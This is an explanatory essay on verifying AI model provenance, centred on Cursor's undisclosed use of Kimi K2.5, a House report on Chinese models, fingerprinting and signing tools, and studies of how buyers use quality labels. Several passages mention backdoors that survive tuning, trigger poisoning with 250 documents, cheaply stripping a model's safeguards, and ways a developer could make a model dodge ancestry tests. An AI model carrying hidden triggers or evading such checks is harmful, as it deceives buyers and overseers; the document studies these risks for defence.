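Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Its maker, the American company Anysphere, offers customers models from OpenAI and Anthropic and also competes with them. On March 19 it launched a cheaper model under its own name, Composer 2, and promised "frontier-level coding intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Cursor then had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers.

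The announcement didn't mention a base model. A developer who goes by Fynn then routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that displays what an application sends over the internet. VentureBeat reports that one request contained the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. The letters "rl" stand for reinforcement learning, which is tuning with rewards. Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and Fynn thought the gap was probably an oversight. Cursor soon closed it. (The Decoder credits Kimi employees with the discovery, but the congressional investigators also attribute it to an independent developer.)

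Within hours, Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed that the company had built Composer 2 on Kimi. He said that about a quarter of the computing had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to name the base of the next model. Moonshot said it was proud to have provided the foundation and that Cursor had access through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models.

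Kimi K2.5's license allows commercial use, but products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have met this requirement at first. Moonshot evidently didn't object, though it's unclear from its reply whether the arrangement with Fireworks had replaced the requirement.

### What buyers learned about quality

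Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own programming test, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor, 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Composer 2 cost a tenth as much as Opus. Fynn's discovery didn't change the scores or the price, because the model was the same and the scores already reflected whatever Kimi had contributed to its programming ability.

Knowing the base model could still help a buyer predict faults that the tests don't cover, but only if models built on Kimi have such faults more or less often than other models with similar scores. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, so a buyer in March 2026 had little basis for raising or lowering her estimate.

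A buyer who distrusted Cursor's own test might even have been reassured to learn that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat describes Kimi K2.5 as competitive with the best models at long tasks that use software tools, and argues that Western developers offered few strong open-weight alternatives at the time. Cursor presumably picked it for its performance. Other buyers would have been put off by a Chinese base, however good it was. Since buyers disagree about whether a Chinese base is a bad sign, they could not have inferred much about quality from Cursor's silence.

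Cursor's likely motives for the silence also have little to do with quality. According to The Decoder, naming Kimi would have meant admitting that Cursor couldn't build a leading model from scratch. VentureBeat adds that investors valued the company at nearly $30 billion as an AI research firm, and that using a Chinese base model was politically sensitive.

The omission may have been more informative than the identity of the base model. A customer who learns that a company left out an important fact has reason to trust its other claims less, including a score on a test that outsiders can't repeat.

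Robinson's figure of one quarter doesn't help much either, because it measures computing rather than behavior. Cursor's training could have changed most of how Kimi writes code while barely changing how it handles other subjects. Researchers have also shown that a backdoor planted in a model can survive later tuning.

### What the House committees found

Composer 2 is one of three case studies in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report that the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published on November 20, 2026. The committees had written to Anysphere and the rental platform Airbnb in April, and to the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed staff.

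Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

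Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) covers roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation in them that any of the companies had broken a law. In their letter to DoorDash, the chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, acknowledged ordinary business reasons for choosing these models. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) quotes them listing capability, lower cost, customization and less reliance on a few proprietary suppliers.

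Such use is hard to track because a company can download a model without signing a contract or paying its developer. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer, so their payment records would not show whether they use Chinese models. The chairmen add that a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", as Kimi was at Cursor. A company that buys such a product may be using a Chinese model without knowing it.

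The available totals give only a rough idea of how much Chinese models are used. Bot Mutiny reports the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. But downloads don't measure use, since one copy could handle all of Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges, while a student might download ten models and use none. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch between models, were Chinese, but that count excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

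### A provenance standard and a bill of materials

The report's 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials," according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The bill of materials would help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins. The committees also want to keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, evaluate such models systematically, and support American open-weight models.

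With a bill of materials, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi on the first day. It would also help companies further down the supply chain, which can't disclose a base model that their supplier has hidden. But the supplier would write it, so somebody would still have to check it. Researchers can sometimes do this by comparing models' weights or outputs.

The standard would also need to define what counts as an ingredient. If only weights count, Composer 2's list would name only Kimi. The committees argue that much of China's progress rests on distillation from American models, and they cite a September 2026 advisory in which three federal security agencies accuse six Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. They also cite a press estimate that Chinese laboratories pay data-labeling companies in the United States roughly $500 million a year for training data. If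 both claims are right, a Chinese model's full ingredient list could include an American model's outputs and American raters' judgments, and the publisher's country would then be a poor guide to who trained the model.

### A disclosure meant to discourage

Two days before the committees published their report, Reuters wrote that the Trump administration was considering its own disclosure rule. AsiaOne's reprint of the story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), describes discussions between the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The rule would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people familiar with the plan said it was meant to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

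Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. On November 20, it still described the plan as under consideration, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. President Trump had just returned from a notably warm meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping. Congress is also working on a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

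Unlike the California and EU laws, the plan would apply to companies that use a model as well as those that train one. California's legislature wanted to help people compare systems, while this notice is meant to get companies to drop Chinese models to avoid embarrassment, which they might do even if the replacements were no better.

The committees' evidence on capability even favors Chinese models. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. If that ranking is sound, Chinese origin is a mildly favorable sign of capability for a company choosing among open-weight models.

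The rule would also have to specify how much retraining makes a Chinese model American. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian company that owns Reuters, told the news agency that it had "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. Cursor could make a similar argument, since it supplied three quarters of the computing for Composer 2. Reuters lists NVIDIA's Nemotron among the American open-weight models, yet many Nemotron models are derived from Qwen. If the rule went by the publisher's country, Airbnb could switch to one of those Nemotron models and remove the notice from its website while still using a model derived from Qwen.

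### Five risks behind one label

An origin label has to stand for several risks at once, and they depend on different facts.

| Risk | Publisher's country | Base model | Place of hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to users' data | Matters if the publisher also runs the service | Matters little | Matters most |
| Censorship | A clue to the rules the developer followed | Matters most, together with later tuning | Matters if the host filters answers |
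| Hidden security flaws | A clue to motive | Matters most, together with later tuning | Doesn't remove a flaw in the weights |
| Dependence | Affects access to future versions | Matters most for downloaded models | Matters most if only the developer offers the model |
| Legal reach | Matters most for control of the developer | Matters little by itself | Matters most for control of a running service |

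DeepSeek's own app sends users' questions to servers in China, but the committees accept that running a Chinese model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of data reaching China. A notice that Airbnb uses Qwen could still lead guests to believe that Alibaba reads their messages, just as people judged organic cookies to be lower in calories. Naming the company that hosts the model would be more useful to guests.

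Censorship can be part of a model's training, so moving the weights to another country doesn't remove it. Lohn (2026) testified to a congressional commission on China that the Chinese government is aware that AI systems can carry their designers' worldview. Censorship matters more to a news company than to a company that uses a model to answer questions about refunds. Thomson Reuters told Reuters that it retrained Qwen to meet its standards for "safety, accuracy and neutrality". A customer would need to test the retrained model to know how well that worked.

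Hidden flaws are the hardest risk to judge. War on the Rocks, a publication on defense and security, warns that a compromised model can pass leading safety tests and misbehave only after a very specific input. It cites a security firm that had found more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. That count covers the whole site, so it is a better argument for checking every download than for labeling Chinese models. Lohn also cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in a model. If an outsider can get that many documents into a developer's training data, an American model could have the same problem. In the best-known finding about a Chinese model, DeepSeek wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs.

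Several dangers described in the committees' report don't depend on which models American companies use. For an estimated $4,400, someone could strip most of the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, another Chinese developer, and that model can build complete cyberattacks. Attackers can download it whether or not Airbnb uses Qwen, so a notice on Airbnb's website wouldn't stop them.

The chairmen compare dependence on Chinese models to dependence on Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove. DoorDash gave less alarming evidence, estimating that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer changes the terms for later versions. The risk is greater for a company that counts on getting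 the next version. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China to stop making its most powerful models freely downloadable, and the committees note that some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It is therefore more useful for a buyer to know how the supplier plans to replace the base model than where the base model was developed.

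Knowing the publisher's country helps most with judging legal risk. Chinese authorities can give Alibaba orders about its next model, but they have no direct control over an American server running a model it has already released. American authorities can also create legal trouble for users. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese developers found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation, which might cause problems for their American customers.

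### Objections to judging by origin

Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", and that the few Chinese ones run through approved American providers, which keep data and operations separate. This is a good answer on data access, but it doesn't address hidden flaws or censorship, and "overwhelmingly" is hard to interpret without knowing what Airbnb counted. Moolenaar, who welcomed the disclosure plan, replied that risks remain even when companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure.

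The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to politicizing trade and technology, which it said would "only stifle global AI advances". Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* reports that Chinese authorities have also told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws would let the United States monitor those users. If each government warns its citizens about the other's models, a warning alone does little to help a buyer in a third country choose between them.

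NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "open-source models that are excellent should be used" (quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, 2026). NVIDIA sells chips to companies that run such models, so he has a commercial interest in their spread. Smalley reports that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, expects companies and utilities to ignore security and safety to save money. DoorDash has deployed 25 model families, which shows how readily a company will adopt cheap models, but not whether it checked them carefully.

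Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models, whatever their origin, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Access to the market could then depend on passing. But tests can miss a deliberately hidden flaw, and a buyer may still learn something from the base model's origin about who had a motive to hide one. So a power company could reasonably refuse a Chinese base model, even after good test results, as a precaution against a rare disaster. That reasoning is much weaker for a tool that summarizes calls about late check-ins.

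The committees propose evaluating Chinese models systematically, which could show how often those models have particular faults. Buyers would also need results for comparable American models to judge a model by its origin.

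## Testing a model's claimed ancestry

A buyer can check a supplier's account of its base model with a fingerprint, a measurement of a model's weights or outputs that helps to show whether it is related to another model. This is more systematic than looking for a leaked identifier like the one that exposed Composer 2, since a buyer can't count on such a leak. How much a fingerprint can establish depends largely on how much access the tester has.

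### Comparing weights

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* is a free program that compares two models' files. The tester needs downloadable weights, so the kit doesn't work on models that a company offers only as a service.

The kit first compares the models' configuration files, which list details such as the number and size of their layers. If the structures match closely enough, it reports a "Confirmed Match" regardless of the weights. That rule seems too loose. Cisco itself explains that Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral build models from the same components, and that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights or trained new ones. A buyer with such a match should check the weight measurements before accusing anyone of copying.

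When the configuration files don't settle the matter, the kit relies on five measurements of the weights:

- how the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, relate to one another;
- how large those embeddings are, which partly reflects how common each word was in training;
- the values in the small normalization layers, which tuning hardly changes;
- how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last;
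- how closely the weights in corresponding layers agree.

For the first measurement, the kit picks a set of tokens and calculates how similar each one's embedding is to every other's. It does the same for the second model, then checks whether the two sets of similarities are correlated. Cisco says the pattern of similarities is unique to a training run and survives tuning. The kit combines the five results into a score from 0 to 1. It leaves out the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because unrelated developers often use the same one.

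Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and the kit classified 107 (96.4%) correctly. It identified every model that a developer had only tuned or compressed, even when another company had released the result under a new name. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes to a model's structure, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers and half the width, or rebuilding a model's vocabulary for a specialist field.

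That explanation may not cover all four errors. The detailed results in Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* imply that the kit missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. Drastic changes can hide a relationship between models, but it is harder to see how they would make unrelated models match.

The 96.4% may also overstate the test's accuracy. Cisco used a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one, to decide how much weight to give each measurement. Half of the test pairs were related, whereas someone searching a database will mostly compare unrelated models. At one false match in 56, comparing a model with all roughly 150 base models in Cisco's database would produce two or three false matches. The real rate is probably lower, because Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs.

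Cisco has also published rules for deciding when one model descends from another. Similarity isn't enough; the rules require documentation that names the parent, a direct check of the files, or an authoritative outside analysis. Reviewers should label doubtful pairs independent, which makes sense if wrongly claiming descent could start a licensing dispute. But a missed relationship is the greater risk for a buyer worried about an inherited backdoor, so an "independent" label shouldn't reassure her.

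### Comparing outputs

VAIL's method compares models without reading their weights. It runs a model on a fixed set of tokens and records the logits, the scores the model assigns to every possible next token. It uses these to derive a simplified mathematical version of the model, summarizes that version as a list of numbers, and compares the list with another model's. Anyone can obtain logits from a downloaded model, but commercial services usually return only some of them or none.

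*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate VAIL tool for hosted models. The tool repeatedly samples a service's ordinary output and looks for changes in the pattern of answers. Tests with it have also shown that nominally the same model can behave differently at different providers. A customer could use it to learn that a model had changed since she tested it, though not necessarily what the provider had changed.

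### Nemotron and Qwen

In August 2026, Chang and colleagues, who work for Cisco and VAIL, applied both firms' fingerprints to NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA documents each model's base, so the researchers could check the fingerprint results against it.

Each Nemotron model's neighborhood consisted of the models with the most similar fingerprints, the closest 15 in Cisco's catalog and the closest 100 in VAIL's. If three of a model's 15 neighbors in Cisco's catalog are Qwen models, Qwen models make up 20% of the neighborhood. They make up 12% of the whole catalog, so they are 1.67 times as common in the neighborhood.

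| | Cisco (weights) | VAIL (outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the catalog | 184 | 1,159 |
| Qwen's share of the catalog | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen's share of neighbors, Nemotron models built on Qwen | 20.9% (1.74 times) | 28.1% (1.89 times) |
| Qwen's share of neighbors, built on NVIDIA's own base models | 11.9% (0.99 times) | 20.4% (1.37 times) |
| Qwen's share of neighbors, built on Llama | 0% | 3.9% (0.26 times) |

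Both methods put the three groups in the order the researchers had predicted. To test whether this was chance, they shuffled the group labels 100,000 times. No shuffle in Cisco's catalog, and only one in VAIL's, followed the predicted order as strongly as the real labels did. Qwen models also weren't unusually common among the neighbors of Google's or Meta's models, so they don't show up near every model.

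Counting a model's neighbors gives good evidence about groups of models but is a poor test of a single one. In Cisco's catalog, Nemotron models had between one and five Qwen neighbors whether they were built on Qwen or on NVIDIA's own base models, so a buyer who found three couldn't tell which kind she had. She would learn more by comparing her model directly with the Qwen model she suspected it was built on.

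The two methods give different results for Nemotron models built on NVIDIA's own base models. These Nemotron models had extra Qwen neighbors only in VAIL's catalog. Chang and colleagues think VAIL's method may be detecting patterns these models learned from training data written by Qwen, but they can't rule out chance or differences between the catalogs.

They also warn that both catalogs are curated selections, so the multiples would differ in another collection. Some of the Nemotron models are variants from the same series, so the 27 models are weaker evidence than 27 separate projects would be. The groups are based on NVIDIA's own documents, which could be incomplete or wrong.

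Both firms sell tools for checking models, so they benefit if buyers decide that knowing a model's publisher is not enough. The kit is part of Cisco's AI Defense line of security products. Manish Shah, VAIL's chief executive and a coauthor of the study, presented his company's verification technology on the podcast Resilient Cyber. Cisco has published its kit and database, so outsiders can at least try to repeat its half of the work.

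### Academic tests, and how to evade them

Academic researchers have developed tests with a known error rate. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models began training from separate sets of random weights. The method creates altered copies of one model that would have been equally likely if the two models were unrelated, then checks whether the real model resembles the other model more than the copies do. If it resembles the other model more than all 99 copies do, the probability of that happening with unrelated models is one in 100. The test identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open-weight models, and its error rate holds whatever data the developers used.

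*AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports perfect scores on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, including models that developers had heavily modified. Each comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card.

A developer can hide a copied model by rearranging its internal parts, which makes the files look different but leaves the model's answers unchanged. To handle this, *Independence Tests for Language Models* includes a second test that matches parts by how they respond to inputs. This test still works on rearranged copies and can find a single borrowed component inside an otherwise new model.

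Evasion is a bigger problem when the tester sees only text. *Stemma* (2026) needs logits from the suspected parent but only ordinary answers from the model under test. That would suit a case like Composer 2, because anyone can download Kimi K2.5 and customers can query Composer 2. But the method assumes that nobody has adapted the model or its interface to detect or filter the test questions. A developer that lies about its base model has a good reason to make such changes, so a negative result is less reliable when a buyer has good reason to suspect a lie.

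*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests ancestry using the fact that language models remember later training examples better than earlier ones. A developer that recorded the order of its training examples can check whether another model also remembers the later ones better. An unrelated model should not show this pattern. The test can even use text alone, such as a suspected bot's social media posts. It helps developers catch copiers more than it helps buyers, who rarely have the training order. Watermarks also help developers more than buyers. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as features that a developer embeds in its model to recognize descendants later.

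Even a clear resemblance between two models doesn't show how it arose. Course slides from the USC INK Lab list distinguishing tuning from distillation as an open problem, and note that models with similar data and architectures can behave identically without any copying.

### What a signature proves

A signed record can cover facts that no fingerprint reveals, if the developer records them truthfully. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry standard for signing models. The publisher's software calculates a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the list came from that publisher and that the files still match it. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalog this way, although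 *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that enforcing the check on downloads is still manual.

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the files or the accompanying statement since the publisher signed them, but not that the statement is true. A developer can copy a model, write "trained from scratch" in the documentation and sign both, and the signature will pass every check. Signing would at least make the claim harder for the developer to deny later. The standard's designers plan to add fields for training data sources, which would have the same limitation.

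Often the signature doesn't cover the file that people run. Many users download quantized models, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Usually someone other than the original developer makes these smaller versions. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and confirm that it gave an identical file, partly because the file format has no field for the necessary software settings. When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing details for four collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

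Repeating the work is a much stronger check than reading a signed description of it, but training takes far more compute to repeat than quantization does.

The AI bills of materials that the House committees recommend have the same weakness as signed statements, and many are not even signed. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif writes that the two main formats record lineage without cryptographic verification. He proposes a signed statement for every stage from training data to the model's answers, with each statement referring to the one before. This would expose a later substitution, but not a false statement at the first stage.

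### What developers record on Hugging Face

Most developers on Hugging Face provide little that could go into a bill of materials. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the details of 1.9 million models in August 2025 for *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. Developers named a base model for only 29.6% of them and a training dataset for only 7.1%. Some of the other models had no base model, but all of them had training data.

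Developers of more popular models document them better. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. About 39% named a dataset. The average completeness score was still only 54 out of 100, and just 211 bills contained a meaningful description of the model. The tool may have caused some of the gaps, since it found no statement of intended use for any model, although Hugging Face's standard template has a space for one.

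The entries that do exist are often unusable. Stalnaker, in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, studied 760,460 models from July 2024. He found 675 that named themselves as their own base model and 2,501 base-model entries that he couldn't match to any model on the site. Another 16,477 entries left out the owner's name, so "roberta-base", for example, could refer to a well-known model or to any of 39 others. Such errors can persist because a model works just as well with the wrong base model on its page. Stalnaker points out that a conventional program won't run if its list of components is wrong, so somebody notices and corrects it.

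Disclosure has also declined among the models people download most. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models with disclosed and publicly available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. These figures overstate disclosure for tuned models, because the researchers counted only the data used for tuning, not the base model's training data.

### What outsiders still can't check

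A fingerprint may show that a model descends from Qwen, but not which books Alibaba used to train Qwen. A model's weights don't contain a list of its training data, and a fingerprint can't reconstruct one.

Distillation through an interface is also hard to prove, because the new model contains no copied weights. Sharif cites an incident in February 2026 in which three AI laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges to extract a leading model's abilities. The company that runs the copied model can look for such traffic in its own records, but customers of the new model can't see those records.

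Customers of a hosted service can't be sure which model they are using. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, cites audits in which a substantial share of commercial services deviated from the developer's reference weights. Bruckner's method identifies a model from the distribution of its single-token answers, which requires far less output than earlier tests. But *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) warns that evidence for a model family doesn't prove which version is running, or that the service sends every request to the same model.

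### Proving what went into training

Cryptographers are trying to let developers prove what data they used without publishing it. They rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was done correctly while keeping its inputs secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit. The developer publishes codes that commit it to a specific dataset and set of weights without revealing either, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask about the hidden data, such as whether it includes the questions from a particular test, and receive an answer with a proof.

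A complete proof of this kind would catch omissions that a mass-balance audit misses. A developer that trained on a pirated library but left it out of the committed dataset couldn't prove that the dataset had produced the model's weights.

The obstacle is the amount of computation required, because the proof has to cover every step of training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as impractical for large language models and proves something easier. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor chooses test passages, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. For the operations benchmarked in the paper, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This could support a trustworthy performance label for a secret model, but the auditor learns nothing about where the training data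 came from.

*ZKPROV* (2025) stays closer to the original aim by tying a model's answers to an authorized dataset without proving every training step. Erfan and colleagues mention another approach, in which secure hardware certifies the data and settings used in a training run. This avoids the need to prove the whole calculation mathematically, but the buyer has to trust the hardware and its maker.

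Even a perfect proof would only identify which files the developer used. It could show that the developer had tuned a model on these 50,000 ratings, but not that physicians had written them. A reviewer would still have to check who the raters were, though she would know she had the ratings used in tuning.

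## Experiments on how people use quality information about AI

Even a verified training record helps buyers only if it leads them to better models. A label can raise people's trust in an AI system without helping them trust the right systems. To test whether a label helps, an experiment has to include both good and bad systems and check whether people choose the good ones, but most researchers have measured only trust.

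### Picking from a pool of ten

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They then learned whether the answer was right. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, which the researchers converted into a small cash bonus.

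Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. The pool changed after every decision, so participants could not find one good system and keep using it.

Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy on an earlier test, which was either about 65% or about 90%. All the good systems had the higher figure, but so did a third of the bad ones. These represented systems that test well but fail in use because of poor training data. One more group, of 30 people, also saw whether each system's data quality was low or high, which identified the good systems with certainty. The researchers tested this only with a pool that contained nine bad systems.

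| Bad systems in the pool | Chance that a system with the higher accuracy figure is good | Correct answers from such systems, on average | Extra coins per ten decisions from seeing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 88% | 81% | 36.4 |
| 6 of 10 | 67% | 65% | 23.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 25% | 34% | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

The gain of 36.4 coins amounts to about 1.2 more correct answers out of ten. Like any label, the accuracy figure became less informative as more of the systems carrying it were bad.

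Seeing accuracy figures helped people choose between systems, but not decide whether to use one. Based on earlier research, Erlei and colleagues expected participants to get about 55% of decisions right on their own. With six bad systems, a system picked blindly would be right 45% of the time, and one picked for its higher accuracy figure would be right 65% of the time. Only people who saw accuracy figures therefore had good reason to delegate, but those who didn't see them delegated about as often. With nine bad systems, people in these two groups still delegated about a third of their decisions, most of which they would have done better to make themselves. Their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved with practice.

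Participants with full information almost never chose a bad system, and they earned 91 coins more per ten decisions than people who saw only names. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the 30 decisions, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected to earn by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but they didn't test these explanations. Seeing nine bad systems next to the good one may also have discouraged people from delegating, in which case full information would work better in a market with fewer bad systems.

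These results are stronger evidence for accuracy labels than for training records. The researchers judged what the data meant for performance and gave participants only a rating of "low" or "high", without describing the data. A buyer who reads that a developer used Common Crawl and licensed images has to make that judgment herself. Erlei and colleagues recommend that regulators require simple cues such as accuracy and data provenance, but their experiment didn't test whether people can use a list of sources.

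### Judging the data directly

Other researchers have tested whether people can judge training data by looking at it. Penn State describes a study in which participants saw examples used to train a system that recognizes emotions. All the happy faces were white and all the unhappy faces were Black, but most participants didn't notice the bias, though Black participants were more likely to. According to the paper, *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), users instead relied on the system's performance to judge whether it was biased.

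People can spot this pattern without technical knowledge, but a comparable flaw in a dataset of trillions of tokens would be much harder to find. A written summary might work better than the pictures, since the sentence "every happy face was white" would be hard to miss. But someone would first have to notice the problem and be willing to write it down.

Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, studied how people respond to learning how well an AI system's training data was labelled. The 430 participants found carefully labelled data more credible, which increased their trust in the system. This effect on trust disappeared once they saw the system make racially biased predictions. Participants were right to give performance more weight, but buyers of AI models often can't see the failures that matter most. Penn State also reports that biased performance lowered participants'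 trust without reducing their desire to use the system again, so a change in trust may not change what people buy.

*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, came closer to testing disclosure of who trained a model. Participants who saw signs that the training data, or the people who labelled it, were racially diverse tended to expect a fairer algorithm and trust it more. That expectation may often be reasonable, but knowing who the labellers were doesn't establish how much they changed the model, and the same is true of doctors who rate a chatbot's answers.

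### An American or a Chinese name

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, varied the stated country of a chatbot's developer. In April 2026, 403 American adults debated the chatbot for three rounds, either about government surveillance or about whether social media makes people stupid. Some read that it was DiscoveryAI, developed by an American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, developed by a Chinese company. Everyone talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against the participant's opinion. The researchers excluded people who couldn't correctly recall the chatbot's name and country afterwards.

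Participants moved about ten points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. The chatbot's stated country made no detectable difference, and the study was large enough to rule out all but a small effect. Before the debate, participants rated the chatbot labelled Chinese about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on good intentions and integrity, but they expected it to be just as competent. They were right about competence because both chatbots were the same model, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed a real difference.

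Liu and colleagues conclude that origin labels alone may offer weak protection against foreign influence. The evidence is less direct for buyers' choices, because someone can find a chatbot's arguments convincing and still refuse to pay for the chatbot. The companies were also fictional, whereas a real company like DeepSeek has a reputation.

*How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?* (Chua and Han, 2026) did find an effect of origin in a smaller experiment. The 139 participants were asked about news that an AI fact-checker had flagged, and how credible they found it depended on whether the fact-checker was American or Chinese. The two results may differ because people in a debate can weigh the arguments, whereas readers of a warning flag have little to go on except its source.

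Users can also have good reasons to care about the developer's country that have nothing to do with accuracy. A graduate student in China, quoted in Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, uses DeepSeek to keep her data away from the American government, but prefers ChatGPT when she wants to complain about her university, so that the Chinese government won't know what she said. Another user did link origin to quality, saying that foreign AI doesn't really understand Chinese society.

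### A seal of approval

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of certification that used an existing Swiss seal, the Digital Trust Label. The label requires an outside audit against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. In a survey, 302 people, representative of the Swiss population by age and gender, rated how much they would trust AI in two imagined situations, one with high stakes, such as a medical diagnosis, and one with low stakes, such as choosing music. They then read about the label and rated the same situations again, supposing that the AI had earned it.

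Average trust rose from 49 to 58 out of 100 when the stakes were high and from 67 to 73 when they were low. The study had no control group, so some of the increase may have come from asking people the same question before and after describing a reassuring label to them. It also involved no working AI system, so it measured how much people trusted a label, not whether that trust was justified.

Some people may have taken the label to cover more than it did. Its reliability criteria cover things like keeping the service running, and people interviewed before the survey complained that it gave no measure of accuracy. One wanted to know whether an AI had been right 99% of the time or only 80%. Some feared that a label without such figures would encourage "blind trust". In the survey, 214 people said they would be more likely to accept a labelled AI's decision, but only 167 agreed that the label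 addressed their concerns about AI. So at least 47 people were more willing to accept a labelled AI's decision without agreeing that the label addressed their concerns. Shoppers who judged organic cookies to be lower in calories made a similar mistake.

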